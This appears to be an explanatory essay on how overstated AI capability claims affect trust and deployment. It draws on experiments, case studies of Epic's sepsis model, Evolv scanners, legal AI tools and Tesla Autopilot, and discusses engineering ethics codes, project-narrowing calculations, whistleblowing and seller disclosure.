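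A low accuracy figure can also raise trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether a text was deceptive, with a model's help. Any statement about the model's accuracy made participants trust it more, even a figure of 50%, which a coin flip would score if half the texts were deceptive. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers explained the 50% as a frequency. However, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies could help people understand a stated accuracy without necessarily helping them rely on the system appropriately.

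A product description can raise users' expectations without giving any figures. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two online experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, in which people solved word puzzles. Some wrongly believed that an AI was adapting the puzzles to help them. They expected to do better, and in the second experiment they also rated their own performance more highly, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of the other participants.

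Warnings seem to do little to change the expectations people already have. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers told some participants that an AI would make them perform worse at a task. No AI was present, but participants performed somewhat better when they believed one was, whichever description they had read. The researchers concluded that their negative description had some effect but mattered less than what people already believed about AI. A vendor that keeps quiet about a weak product may therefore benefit from other companies' claims.

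People in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tried to spot the liar in game-show transcripts with advice from an AI that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. When they weren't told how accurate the AI was, those with the least accurate AI did worse than they would have done alone. They recovered when they learned its true accuracy.

### Does experience correct a false promise?

Showing people a model's actual results can partly correct the effect of an overstated claim. Halfway through their first experiment, Yin and colleagues showed participants how they and the model had done so far. The model had been right 80% of the time in every group. The originally stated accuracy still affected how often participants switched to the model's answer afterwards, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation, down from 6%.

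The second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. The effect of the stated figure was no longer detectable after participants found that the model had been right only 55% of the time, but it persisted when they found that the model had been right every time. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people and a wider gap between the stated figures (50% and 90%), the effect persisted even after participants saw a poor score. Participants seemed to trust the model more after seeing that it had outperformed them, unless it had done much worse than promised.

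Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, later also showed people a model's confidence in each prediction. The model's stated and observed accuracy both generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence did.

Outside the laboratory, people learn how accurate a tool is best when they can see the right answer in the course of their work. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings. The drivers could compare its estimates with what they had earned by the end of the day. Whether they planned to keep relying on the tool depended on how accurate its estimates had seemed to them, and their general trust in it had no significant effect.

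An insurer that has stopped checking is in a much worse position. Customers will complain if it underpays them but rarely if it overpays them, so it hears about only some of the errors. Because it believed the promise, it reassigned the staff who would have found the others. Experience can also mislead people who are paying attention. The developers in METR's first trial mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

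These experiments mostly involved members of the public with little at stake, and Yin and colleagues warned that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently. The experiments show that a system's stated accuracy can change how much people rely on it, but the size of the effect in a hospital or a school is much less certain.

### Epic's sepsis predictor

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the range on the model's fact sheet as 76% to 83%.

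That range measures how often the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, which is different from accuracy. Random guessing would get 50%. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, a hospital system in Ann Arbor, tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and got 63%. They excluded scores for patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had already intervened, since those alerts came too late to be useful. Their 2021 paper also reported that, at the alert setting studied, the model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all stays.

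Epic may have calculated its figure correctly. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic "isn't wrong", and that the two sides define sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Even if the figure was correct, the fact sheet was misleading, because a hospital buys the model to find sick patients before its doctors do, and the figure didn't measure that.

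Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Those hospitals had the most to gain from a good predictor, and a single national figure would overstate how well the model works for them.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Evidence on the older version kept getting worse. In a study of 77,582 patients, summarised by 2 Minute Medicine, Kamran and colleagues found that the model scored 62% on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but did about as well as chance on those made before doctors started treatment. It had apparently been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital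 group in New York, reviewed 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients and 34 sites, TechTarget reports. The sepsis model averaged 65%, which may understate the current version's performance because the review included studies from as far back as 2018.

The Michigan researchers measured predictions and not what hospitals did with them, so this evidence doesn't show how many patients were harmed because a hospital believed the fact sheet. Doctors and nurses were still watching these patients, so a missed alert would do harm mainly where staff had come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. The false alarms were a burden everywhere, since a nurse who answers one has less time for other patients.

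### Evolv's scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. According to the FTC, the company advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. By late 2024 its scanners were in more than 800 schools in 40 states.

The BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that Evolv's scanner had already missed 42% of large knives in a test of 24 walk-throughs, which would be 10 misses. With so few trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 61%, but even 25% is far from detecting "all weapons". NCS⁴, a sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, ran the test. IPVM, a research publisher that covers the security industry, obtained the unredacted report and wrote that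 until then only Evolv had controlled it.

The school board in Utica, New York, bought the system for 13 schools in March 2022. On October 31, a student at Proctor High School stabbed another with a seven-inch knife that the scanner had failed to detect. The district's acting superintendent said one of the machines also missed a service weapon carried through it by a police officer (Education Week, 2023). The superintendent thought the system might stop a rifle or a bomb, but said that high school students mostly carry knives. The capability claim was too broad for this buyer's needs.

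After the stabbing, officials made the scanner more sensitive, and its false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means it stopped half of all harmless students, a school of 1,000 would have had to search about 500 of them every morning, with staff it was supposed to do without to achieve the 70% saving. Utica's high school switched to airport-style metal detectors and bag scanners, which take longer, but administrators trust them more to find knives. The district kept the Evolv machines in its elementary and middle schools.

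Labour is a large part of the cost of such a system. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* describes a district that pays $70,000 a year to lease its scanners ($280,000 over four years) and $250,000 a year for staff. The district still considers the scanners an effective deterrent.

Evolv settled with the FTC in November 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. It had to let some schools cancel their contracts, which by its own account covered about 4% of its units. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) carries the company's statement that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. Evolv has continued to gain customers, including 70 in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). The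 scanners do find guns, including one at a Texas high school in November, according to KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026). If Evolv had honestly distinguished guns from knives in its claims, it might have sold nearly as many scanners, and Utica would have known to keep looking for knives.

### Legal research tools

Language models sometimes invent court cases, and judges punish lawyers who cite them. Companies that sell legal databases responded with tools that retrieve real documents before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its assistant did not make up facts.

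*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI legal research products on just over 200 legal questions, following a preregistered plan. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on about 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 without a legal database. The tests date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about today's products.

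LexisNexis's promise was narrower than what the researchers measured. A citation is "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense if it links to a real case, even if that case does not support the claim it is cited for. A lawyer who reads the phrase quickly may well think it covers the answer too.

If a lawyer needs ten minutes to read a cited case, at $300 an hour, each check costs $50. In May 2025 a court-appointed special master in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief in which roughly nine of 27 citations were wrong and at least two of the cases did not exist. If a bad citation costs that much, then by the checking rule it is worth checking whenever more than about one citation in 600 is bad, so only a promise of almost perfect citations could make it sensible to skip the check.

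The lawyer who prepared the outline for that brief used CoCounsel (Casetext's assistant), Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, a general-purpose model. The public record doesn't show which of them produced the invented cases, so we can't blame a legal vendor's advertising. The second firm did not check the material it received either, although every lawyer is supposed to.

### Cars called Autopilot

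Tesla sells driver-assistance software under names that suggest the car drives itself. Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates on highways, and Full Self-Driving also handles city streets, but the driver has to supervise both. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's marketing starting in May 2021 described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV found that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles then and still could not in December 2025.

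Direct evidence indicates that a system's name affects what people believe about it. In a 2019 phone survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, 48% of the drivers asked about a system called "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. The share was 33% or lower for each of the four rival names in the survey. The survey measured opinions, though, and drivers may be more careful on the road than their answers suggest.

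On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove a Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had Autopilot on, and testified at trial that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla argued that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system. In August 2025 jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

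Tesla challenged the verdict partly because the jury had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Electrek (2026) reports that the judge rejected this argument, and Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the judge found the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. The case is now before a federal appeals court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief in July urging the judges to throw out the award.

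Tesla has settled other fatal cases before a jury could decide them. One involved a 2023 crash that also prompted a federal defect investigation (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). Another involved a crash into a parked fire truck the same year, and the trial would have examined Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026).

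Regulators have had more effect on Tesla's product names. Electrek (2026) reports that an administrative judge in California found Tesla was following a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Tesla replied that not one customer had come forward to report a problem, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). That is weak evidence, since a driver who misunderstands a system has no reason to complain before a crash. Tesla had already changed one name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and by February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, which allowed it to avoid a 30-day suspension of its sales licence (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

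Colliander (2026), in *Domstol*, reports that on October 29 a Seoul court rejected refund claims from 88 owners, reasoning that the Full Self-Driving package had never promised cars that needed no human involvement. The court and the DMV looked at different things. A contract can describe a product accurately while the product's name and advertising mislead drivers, who probably remember the name better than the contract.

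### How much of the harm comes from the claim?

Many practitioners would say that AI deployments go wrong because the buyer has poor data, hurried managers and a purchasing department that doesn't test what it buys, and that sales claims have little to do with it.

The cases partly support this. Somebody at the second law firm could have looked up the 27 citations in an afternoon, and McGee was looking for a phone. RAND's interviews about failed AI projects also pointed mostly to problems inside the buyer's organisation. Some accidents blamed on a system turn out to have another cause. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in Texas in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

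An overclaim causes a loss only if the buyer would have acted differently on the true figure. If the insurer's manager has already promised the board to cut all the checkers and would do so at any error rate, the insurer loses $860,000 whether the vendor promises an error rate of 1% or 8.6%. The overclaim also makes no difference if the insurer bears only $20 of each $100 error and its customers bear the rest. Checking then saves the insurer money only if the error rate is above 25%, so it would skip the checks even if it knew the true rate.

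An overclaim can also do more harm when the buyer is poorly equipped to check it. An insurer with a careful purchasing department would spend $2,500 on a sample, discover the true rate and lose very little from the vendor's exaggeration, while an insurer without one has only the vendor's word. If the seller holds the unfavourable test results, as IPVM says Evolv did, even a diligent buyer may not find out in time.

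The strongest evidence comes from randomised experiments, which show that people follow a model more when its stated accuracy is higher, and from independent tests, which show that particular products fell short of their sellers' claims. There is little evidence on how claims affect deployment decisions, because we rarely know what a particular deployer believed when it decided how many staff to keep. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson noted that the FTC's complaint alleged Evolv's misstatements induced customers to buy, but the case settled, so no court tested the allegation. The 33% share of fault in the Florida verdict doesn't isolate the effect of the marketing either, because jurors were also judging the car's design.

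In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in a lawsuit by Californian Tesla buyers over a statement that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges would not let thousands of buyers sue together because they could not show that every one of them had seen the statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked a larger panel to reconsider.

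Before it signs a contract, a deployer could write down which error rate it is relying on and what it would do differently if the rate were twice as high.

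## When practitioners should narrow or decline a project

Suppose an integrator is installing the system that an insurer bought on a promise of 1% errors, and finds before launch that the true rate is 8.6%. The integrator could carry on as planned, give the system fewer insurance claims to handle, run a longer trial, or turn the work down. Professional codes of ethics for engineers and programmers broadly agree that the integrator should tell the insurer the true rate, but they offer much less help in deciding whether to go ahead.

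### What the codes require

The Software Engineering Code, published as the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, is the most detailed code. The society wrote it with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), another professional body, and both had adopted it by 1999.

Several clauses of the Software Engineering Code of Ethics apply before a project starts. Engineers should work only where they are competent and be open about gaps in their experience (2.01). They should make sure they are qualified for any project they propose (3.04) and that its goals are achievable (3.02). Clause 3.09 requires realistic numerical estimates of cost, schedule, staffing, quality and outcomes, and an assessment of their uncertainty. An integrator that forecasts "99% accuracy" without a range breaks this clause even if the system turns out to be 99% accurate.

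Clause 6.07 forbids false, misleading, speculative, and vacuous claims about software, so on a strict reading it rules out puffery that the law would tolerate.

Clause 2.06 matters most for a troubled project. An engineer who thinks a project is likely to fail or cost too much must collect evidence, document the problem and promptly tell the client or employer. The engineer's opinion is enough to trigger this duty. Clause 1.03 gives engineers something close to a veto, because they may approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe, meets its specification and has passed appropriate tests. Managers must not ask engineers to break the code (5.11) or punish anyone for raising ethical concerns (5.12). Under clause 6.10, engineers must avoid businesses that conflict with the code, which arguably include a vendor that keeps overclaiming.

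No clause requires an engineer to refuse a project just because it is likely to fail. The word "refuse" appears only in clause 4.06, which is about joining professional bodies despite undisclosed conflicts of interest. An engineer can give honest estimates, warn the client in writing and then spend a year on a project that is likely to fail, without breaking an explicit rule. The best argument for an implied duty to leave is clause 3.02, on achievable goals, because leaving may be the only way to comply if the goals are unachievable and the client won't change them. But the clauses all apply "as appropriate", so an engineer who stays could reasonably disagree.

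The code became stricter in some respects as its drafters revised it. *Software Engineering Code of Ethics* (Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson, 1997) presents a draft for comment that required engineers to inform the client of a failing project, but not to document the problem or collect evidence. The draft also had no clause against punishing people who raise concerns. But it called for engineers to report any suspected violation to the authorities, while under the final version they should generally talk to the people involved first.

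The ACM (2018) code, which covers all computing work, comes closer to a right to refuse. Under the code, members should assess whether an assignment is feasible and advisable, and let their ethical judgement decide whether to work on it. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, the people responsible should reassess them often or not deploy the system. Where misuse or harm is predictable, the best option may be not to build the system, although that advice appears in a principle about security.

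The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States requires engineers to tell clients or employers when they believe a project will not succeed. If a client insists on plans that break engineering standards, engineers must withdraw and notify the authorities. The withdrawal rule is useful for a bridge, but an integrator may struggle to find an equivalent standard for a system that handles insurance claims.

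| Code | Claims and estimates | Warning of likely failure | Refusing or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Computer Society | Numerical estimates with uncertainty; no vacuous or speculative claims | Required, with evidence | Avoid businesses that conflict with the code |
| ACM | Full disclosure of capabilities and limits | No specific clause, but members must report risks of harm | Own ethical judgement decides |
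| NSPE | Objective and truthful reports | Required | Withdraw over plans that break standards |
| IEEE | Honest, realistic claims and estimates | No clause | No clause on failing projects |
| BCS | No misrepresenting or withholding of performance information | No clause | Turn down work beyond one's competence |

The last two rows are for the IEEE, the international engineering body that includes the Computer Society, and BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT in Britain. IEEE members may take on a task they are unqualified for if they fully disclose their limitations, whereas BCS members should take on only work within their competence. An older BCS code suggested judging competence by asking whether the person knows the technology or something similar, has completed similar jobs, and understands the client's business well enough. Few integrators could answer yes to all three questions about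 a newly released model.

The BCS rule on performance information makes an exception for people who are lawfully prevented from disclosing it by a duty of confidentiality. If the integrator signs a confidentiality agreement covering the vendor's test results, it may be unable to tell the insurer about them. Before signing, it should read the agreement and insist on the right to share anything it learns from the insurer's own cases.

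### Narrowing the project

The integrator now looks at which claims the system gets wrong. Of the insurer's 100,000 claims a year, 60,000 are routine, and the system gets 1% of them wrong. The other 40,000 are unusual, and it gets 20% of those wrong. As before, an error costs $100 and a check costs $5. Suppose also that staff can handle a claim without the system for $8 and make no errors, an assumption that favors the staff.

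| Cost per claim | Routine | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | $1 | $20 |
| System, with staff checking every decision | $5 | $5 |
| Staff alone | $8 | $8 |

The cheapest plan is to let the system handle routine claims alone and have staff check its decisions on the unusual ones. That costs $260,000, with $60,000 in errors and $200,000 in checks. Checking every decision costs $500,000, having staff do all the work costs $800,000, and full automation costs $860,000. These figures leave out the vendor's fee.

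If full automation were the only option, the integrator would be right to advise against it, because the insurer would do better with no system. But if the integrator stopped there, the insurer would miss out on the $540,000 a year that the narrower plan would save compared with having staff do everything. Narrowing a project is worthwhile whenever some kinds of case pass the checking rule and others fail it, as long as the client can tell them apart before the system acts.

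That last condition doesn't have to hold perfectly. Each unusual claim misclassified as routine adds $15, because it costs $20 in expected errors instead of $5 for a check. The narrow plan remains cheaper than checking everything until 16,000 unusual claims, or 40% of them, are misclassified.

The plan is more sensitive to the quality of the checks. If staff catch only 80% of the errors on unusual claims, each of those claims costs $5 for the check and $4 for missed errors. The total of $9 is a dollar more than having staff handle the claim alone, so the insurer should then keep the system away from unusual claims. Checking is the better choice only if staff catch at least 85% of the errors, which is difficult for people who see the system's answer before they form their own view.

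### Piloting and declining

A pilot is worth running if its result could change the decision. Suppose the integrator hasn't sampled the unusual claims and thinks their error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. Without a pilot, the insurer should check all 40,000 for $200,000, because skipping the checks would cost $440,000 on average. A pilot would have a 50% chance of showing that the rate is 2%, in which case the insurer could skip the checks and lose $80,000 to errors. This would lower its average cost to $140,000, so the pilot is worth up to $60,000 in the first year. A pilot of 400 claims would cost about $2,000.

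If the rate were equally likely to be 10% or 20%, the same test would not help with this decision, because the insurer should check the claims either way. Many pilots are just as unhelpful and are run only because a pilot seems prudent. During a useful pilot, staff should still decide every claim themselves, so that the experiment doesn't harm the insurer's customers.

An integrator should decline a project when no version of it would improve on what the client does now. Suppose the system's errors are spread evenly across all 100,000 claims, so nobody can predict which decisions are wrong, and staff catch only half the errors. The system then costs $8.60 a claim alone and $9.30 with staff checks, while staff alone cost $8. The integrator should decline, even though the overall error rate is the same 8.6% as in the case where a narrower project was so profitable.

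### Is there a duty to decline?

This calculation shows what is best for the insurer. A duty to decline would be stronger, because it would apply even if the insurer wanted to go ahead and was willing to pay. The argument for one needs four premises:

1. The client cannot settle the matter by accepting the risk.
2. The practitioner would contribute to the harm by taking the job.
3. The evidence against the system will still hold once it is running.
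4. Going ahead would do more harm than turning the work down.

One objection to the first premise is that clients can decide for themselves which risks to take. An insurer that knows the error rate may have reasons the integrator can't see, such as a plan to learn from a year of losses, and the integrator's forecast may be wrong. This objection is right when the client risks only its own money, and it probably explains why the codes require a warning and leave the decision to the client.

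But the insurer's customers also bear losses, which they haven't agreed to. Suppose again that the insurer bears only $20 of each $100 error and its customers bear the rest. Unchecked, the 8,000 errors on unusual claims cost the insurer $160,000 a year, which is less than the $200,000 it would spend on checks. A fully informed insurer would therefore save money by skipping the checks, and its customers would lose $640,000 a year. A warning won't help, because the insurer already understands the risk and profits from it.

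The second premise is harder to defend, because another firm will probably take the job. Suppose that if the integrator refuses, the insurer has a 10% chance of giving up the plan and a 90% chance of hiring a rival. If the rival's system is equally good, refusing saves customers an average of $64,000 a year. But if the rival's system gets 25% of unusual claims wrong instead of 20%, customers lose another $160,000 a year when the insurer hires the rival, or $144,000 on average, so refusing would leave them worse off.

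This is a good reason for the integrator to stay while it still has a realistic chance of persuading the insurer to check the unusual claims. If that chance is 30%, staying is better than a refusal that would work 10% of the time. It is a much weaker reason to launch the unchecked system after the insurer has made its final decision. At that point the integrator can justify taking part only by showing that the rival would do worse, and it has an obvious financial interest in believing this. The integrator still can't approve software it believes is unsafe, or repeat the vendor's 1% figure, on the grounds that somebody else would.

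Refusal also works better when a whole profession refuses. A client who needs a licensed engineer's seal on its plans can't easily avoid the NSPE's rule, but nobody needs a licence to install an AI system, so a client who is turned down can more easily find someone else to do it.

The objection to the third premise is that models will improve, and a judgement about what AI cannot do can go out of date within months. But expected improvement is a poor reason to skip the checks today. Suppose the error rate on unusual claims halves every six months, falling from 20% to the break-even 5% in a year. Errors would cost the insurer about $430,000 over that year without checks, while checking would cost $200,000. The insurer would do better to check now and stop once the system has improved. The improvement is also uncertain, because a model that gets better at programming may not get better at unusual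 insurance claims.

The fourth premise is false in most projects. Refusing a project withholds a benefit, and the people who lose it may never find out. In the insurer's case the benefit is $540,000 a year, and customers with routine claims might also get their money sooner. An integrator that exaggerates the risks to stay safe is underclaiming, which also harms its client. The premise holds only if no narrower version would work, or if the client has rejected every one that would.

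All four premises are probably true together in only a small share of projects. In the typical case, the client understands the errors, shifts most of their consequences onto other people and refuses any safeguard, so the practitioner should decline. In most other cases, the practitioner should warn the client and narrow the project.

This duty falls mainly on the firm. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) treats whether to develop a tool at all as a question of business ethics, beyond individual developers' control. The BCS code similarly covers individual conduct, not the nature of the business. A programmer at the integrator can warn people and withhold approval, but only the partners who signed the contract can end it.

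### Setting the terms in advance

Practitioners can make these decisions more reliably by agreeing on some procedures before anyone has a stake in the result.

Reference-class forecasting means predicting a project's outcome from similar projects that have already finished. Flyvbjerg has long promoted it for infrastructure as a remedy for the inside view. Suppose the integrator's engineers estimate 1,000 hours for the insurer's project. The integrator finds that, among its 20 most similar past jobs, the median job took 1.2 times its estimate and four took more than 1.6 times. It should tell the insurer that 1,200 hours has an even chance of being enough, and that 1,600 should be enough four times out of five. This also gives the insurer the assessment of uncertainty that clause 3.09 calls for.

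A hopeful team can choose flattering past projects for comparison, so someone outside the sales process should pick them. Twenty projects are too few to show how common rare disasters are. If one IT project in ten doubles its budget, a set of 20 has about a one in eight chance of containing none that did. For AI work, records of how long it took to clean data or connect old software probably stay useful for years, but accuracy records go out of date with each new model.

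The client uses an acceptance test to decide whether to take delivery. For the insurer, staff could draw unusual claims at random from the past year and agree on the correct decisions before running the system on them. The vendor should not get these claims beforehand, since it could tune the system to them. The test should use the version and setup that will go live, with separate results for routine and unusual claims.

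The insurer also needs a pass mark. Suppose it will stop checking unusual claims only if the system makes 12 or fewer errors on 400 of them. A system with a true error rate of 5%, the break-even point, would pass only about 4% of the time, while one with a true rate of 2% would pass about 94% of the time. The insurer should also fix the number of claims in advance. If the vendor can look at the results every 50 claims and end the test when they look good, a bad system has many more chances to pass.

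A stopping rule commits the client to ending or cutting back a project if a specified event occurs. For example, the insurer could check 200 routine claims a month and return to checking all of them if it finds seven or more errors. At the expected 1% error rate, this rule would cause a false alarm in fewer than 1% of months. If the error rate rose to 5%, the first month's check would trigger the rule about 87% of the time. The checks would cost $12,000 a year. The parties should write the rule down before launch, because escalation of commitment makes it harder to agree on one later.

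Finally, a narrowed or declined project needs a retest date. If the error rate on unusual claims fell to 2%, the insurer could save $120,000 a year by dropping the checks, so each quarter's delay would cost it $30,000. A retest on 400 claims costs $2,000, so running one every quarter is worthwhile if there is more than about a 7% chance that the system has improved enough since the last one. The insurer should also retest the routine claims whenever the vendor changes the model.

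### Do codes change what people do?

Professional bodies still revise their codes of conduct. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code in April, partly because of AI (ICE, 2026). But experiments on whether such codes affect decisions have had discouraging results.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, most based on real questions programmers had posted online. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company had strong ethical standards. The others read that its culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either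 students or professionals.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected a test. It is relevant to capability claims because such software makes a product score better in tests than it performs in use. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write the software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

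Groups of this size can rule out only large effects. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose a particular option, against 59% of the others. That gap could easily be chance, but could also be a modest real effect that the study was too small to detect. People may also answer a questionnaire differently from how they would act at work.

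In a later trial, *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) showed a livelier, multimedia version of the ACM code to some of 225 IT students and professionals. They also found no measurable change in how participants answered ethical dilemmas, and they suggest testing more active kinds of exposure.

Teaching real cases may work better than teaching principles. In the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they had recognised any news stories. None of those 19 would write the test-evading software, but 12 of the other 44 would. The researchers did not assign students to learn about the scandal, so students who follow the news may just be more cautious. Still, a firm that wants its engineers to report failing systems might do better to teach them about Presto or Workado than to give them a code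 of ethics.

These experiments tested whether a code changes people's opinions about what to do. A code might also help someone who already wants to object, by giving them a rule to cite, but the experiments provide little evidence of this. Whether it helps probably depends on the employer, since *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, found that an organisation's culture is critical in shaping ethical practices.

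### Employees who object

An engineer who warns that a project will fail may be risking their job. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which draws on teaching mathematics students, describes how such a dispute can escalate. The employer tells the worker to get on with the job, the worker objects again, and the employer threatens dismissal. The primer accepts that some people will reasonably give in, but adds that mathematicians who can easily find other work may be able to leave. Leaving is much harder for an employee with a family to support or a visa tied to the job.

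The codes' protections, such as clause 5.12, have no legal force, and Gotterbarn and colleagues made clear that codes are not legislation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but not people who report dangers that are still legal. An engineer who says that the insurer's project will lose money is usually reporting a bad decision, not a crime. The engineer may have a better legal position if the vendor is knowingly quoting a false figure to the insurer, because that can be unlawful deception.

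Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discrimination, which she denies.

A case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs resembles the insurer's. Santiago (2026) reports in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* that the department let a worker go after his data showed that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims, even though the department had approved his blog. In September, the department lost a bid to block him.

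Lawmakers have begun to respond, mostly with AI developers in mind. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill, would bar employers from retaliating against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. The National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit, was still campaigning for it in October 2026. California has passed protections, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. New York's attorney general has invited workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). None of these measures clearly covers an integrator's employee who thinks a client is about to automate the wrong claims.

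That employee probably gets more practical protection from procedures the firm agreed to before launch. Under a stopping rule, an engineer who finds seven errors in the monthly sample only has to report the number, because the insurer has already agreed what happens next. Otherwise, the engineer has to accuse colleagues of a mistake, and many people in that position stay quiet.

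## What sellers should disclose, and whether disclosure works

The insurer would not have known that its system got 8.6% of insurance claims wrong if an integrator hadn't checked, although the vendor could have tested for this and published the result. One argument in economics is that honest sellers will disclose such facts even if no law requires it, because buyers will treat silence as bad news.

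Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them and cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by promising at least three. By the same reasoning, the buyer takes a promise of at least six to mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so states the exact number. Paul Milgrom reached the same result independently in 1981.

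The argument also applies to competing AI vendors. Suppose their systems' accuracy is spread evenly between 60% and 100%, and buyers assume that a silent vendor is average, at 80%. Every vendor above 80% gains by publishing its figure. The remaining silent vendors average 70%, so those above 70% publish too, and this continues until buyers assume that a silent vendor is at 60%. A buyer who reasoned this way would read "more than 90% accurate" as 90%, and would give no credit for "up to 95%", which is consistent with any lower figure.

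If all this held in practice, a law against lying would be enough, and mandatory disclosure laws would add nothing. The argument depends on four premises: the seller knows the quality, buyers can verify what the seller states, buyers notice what is missing, and disclosure costs almost nothing.

### Testing the premises on AI

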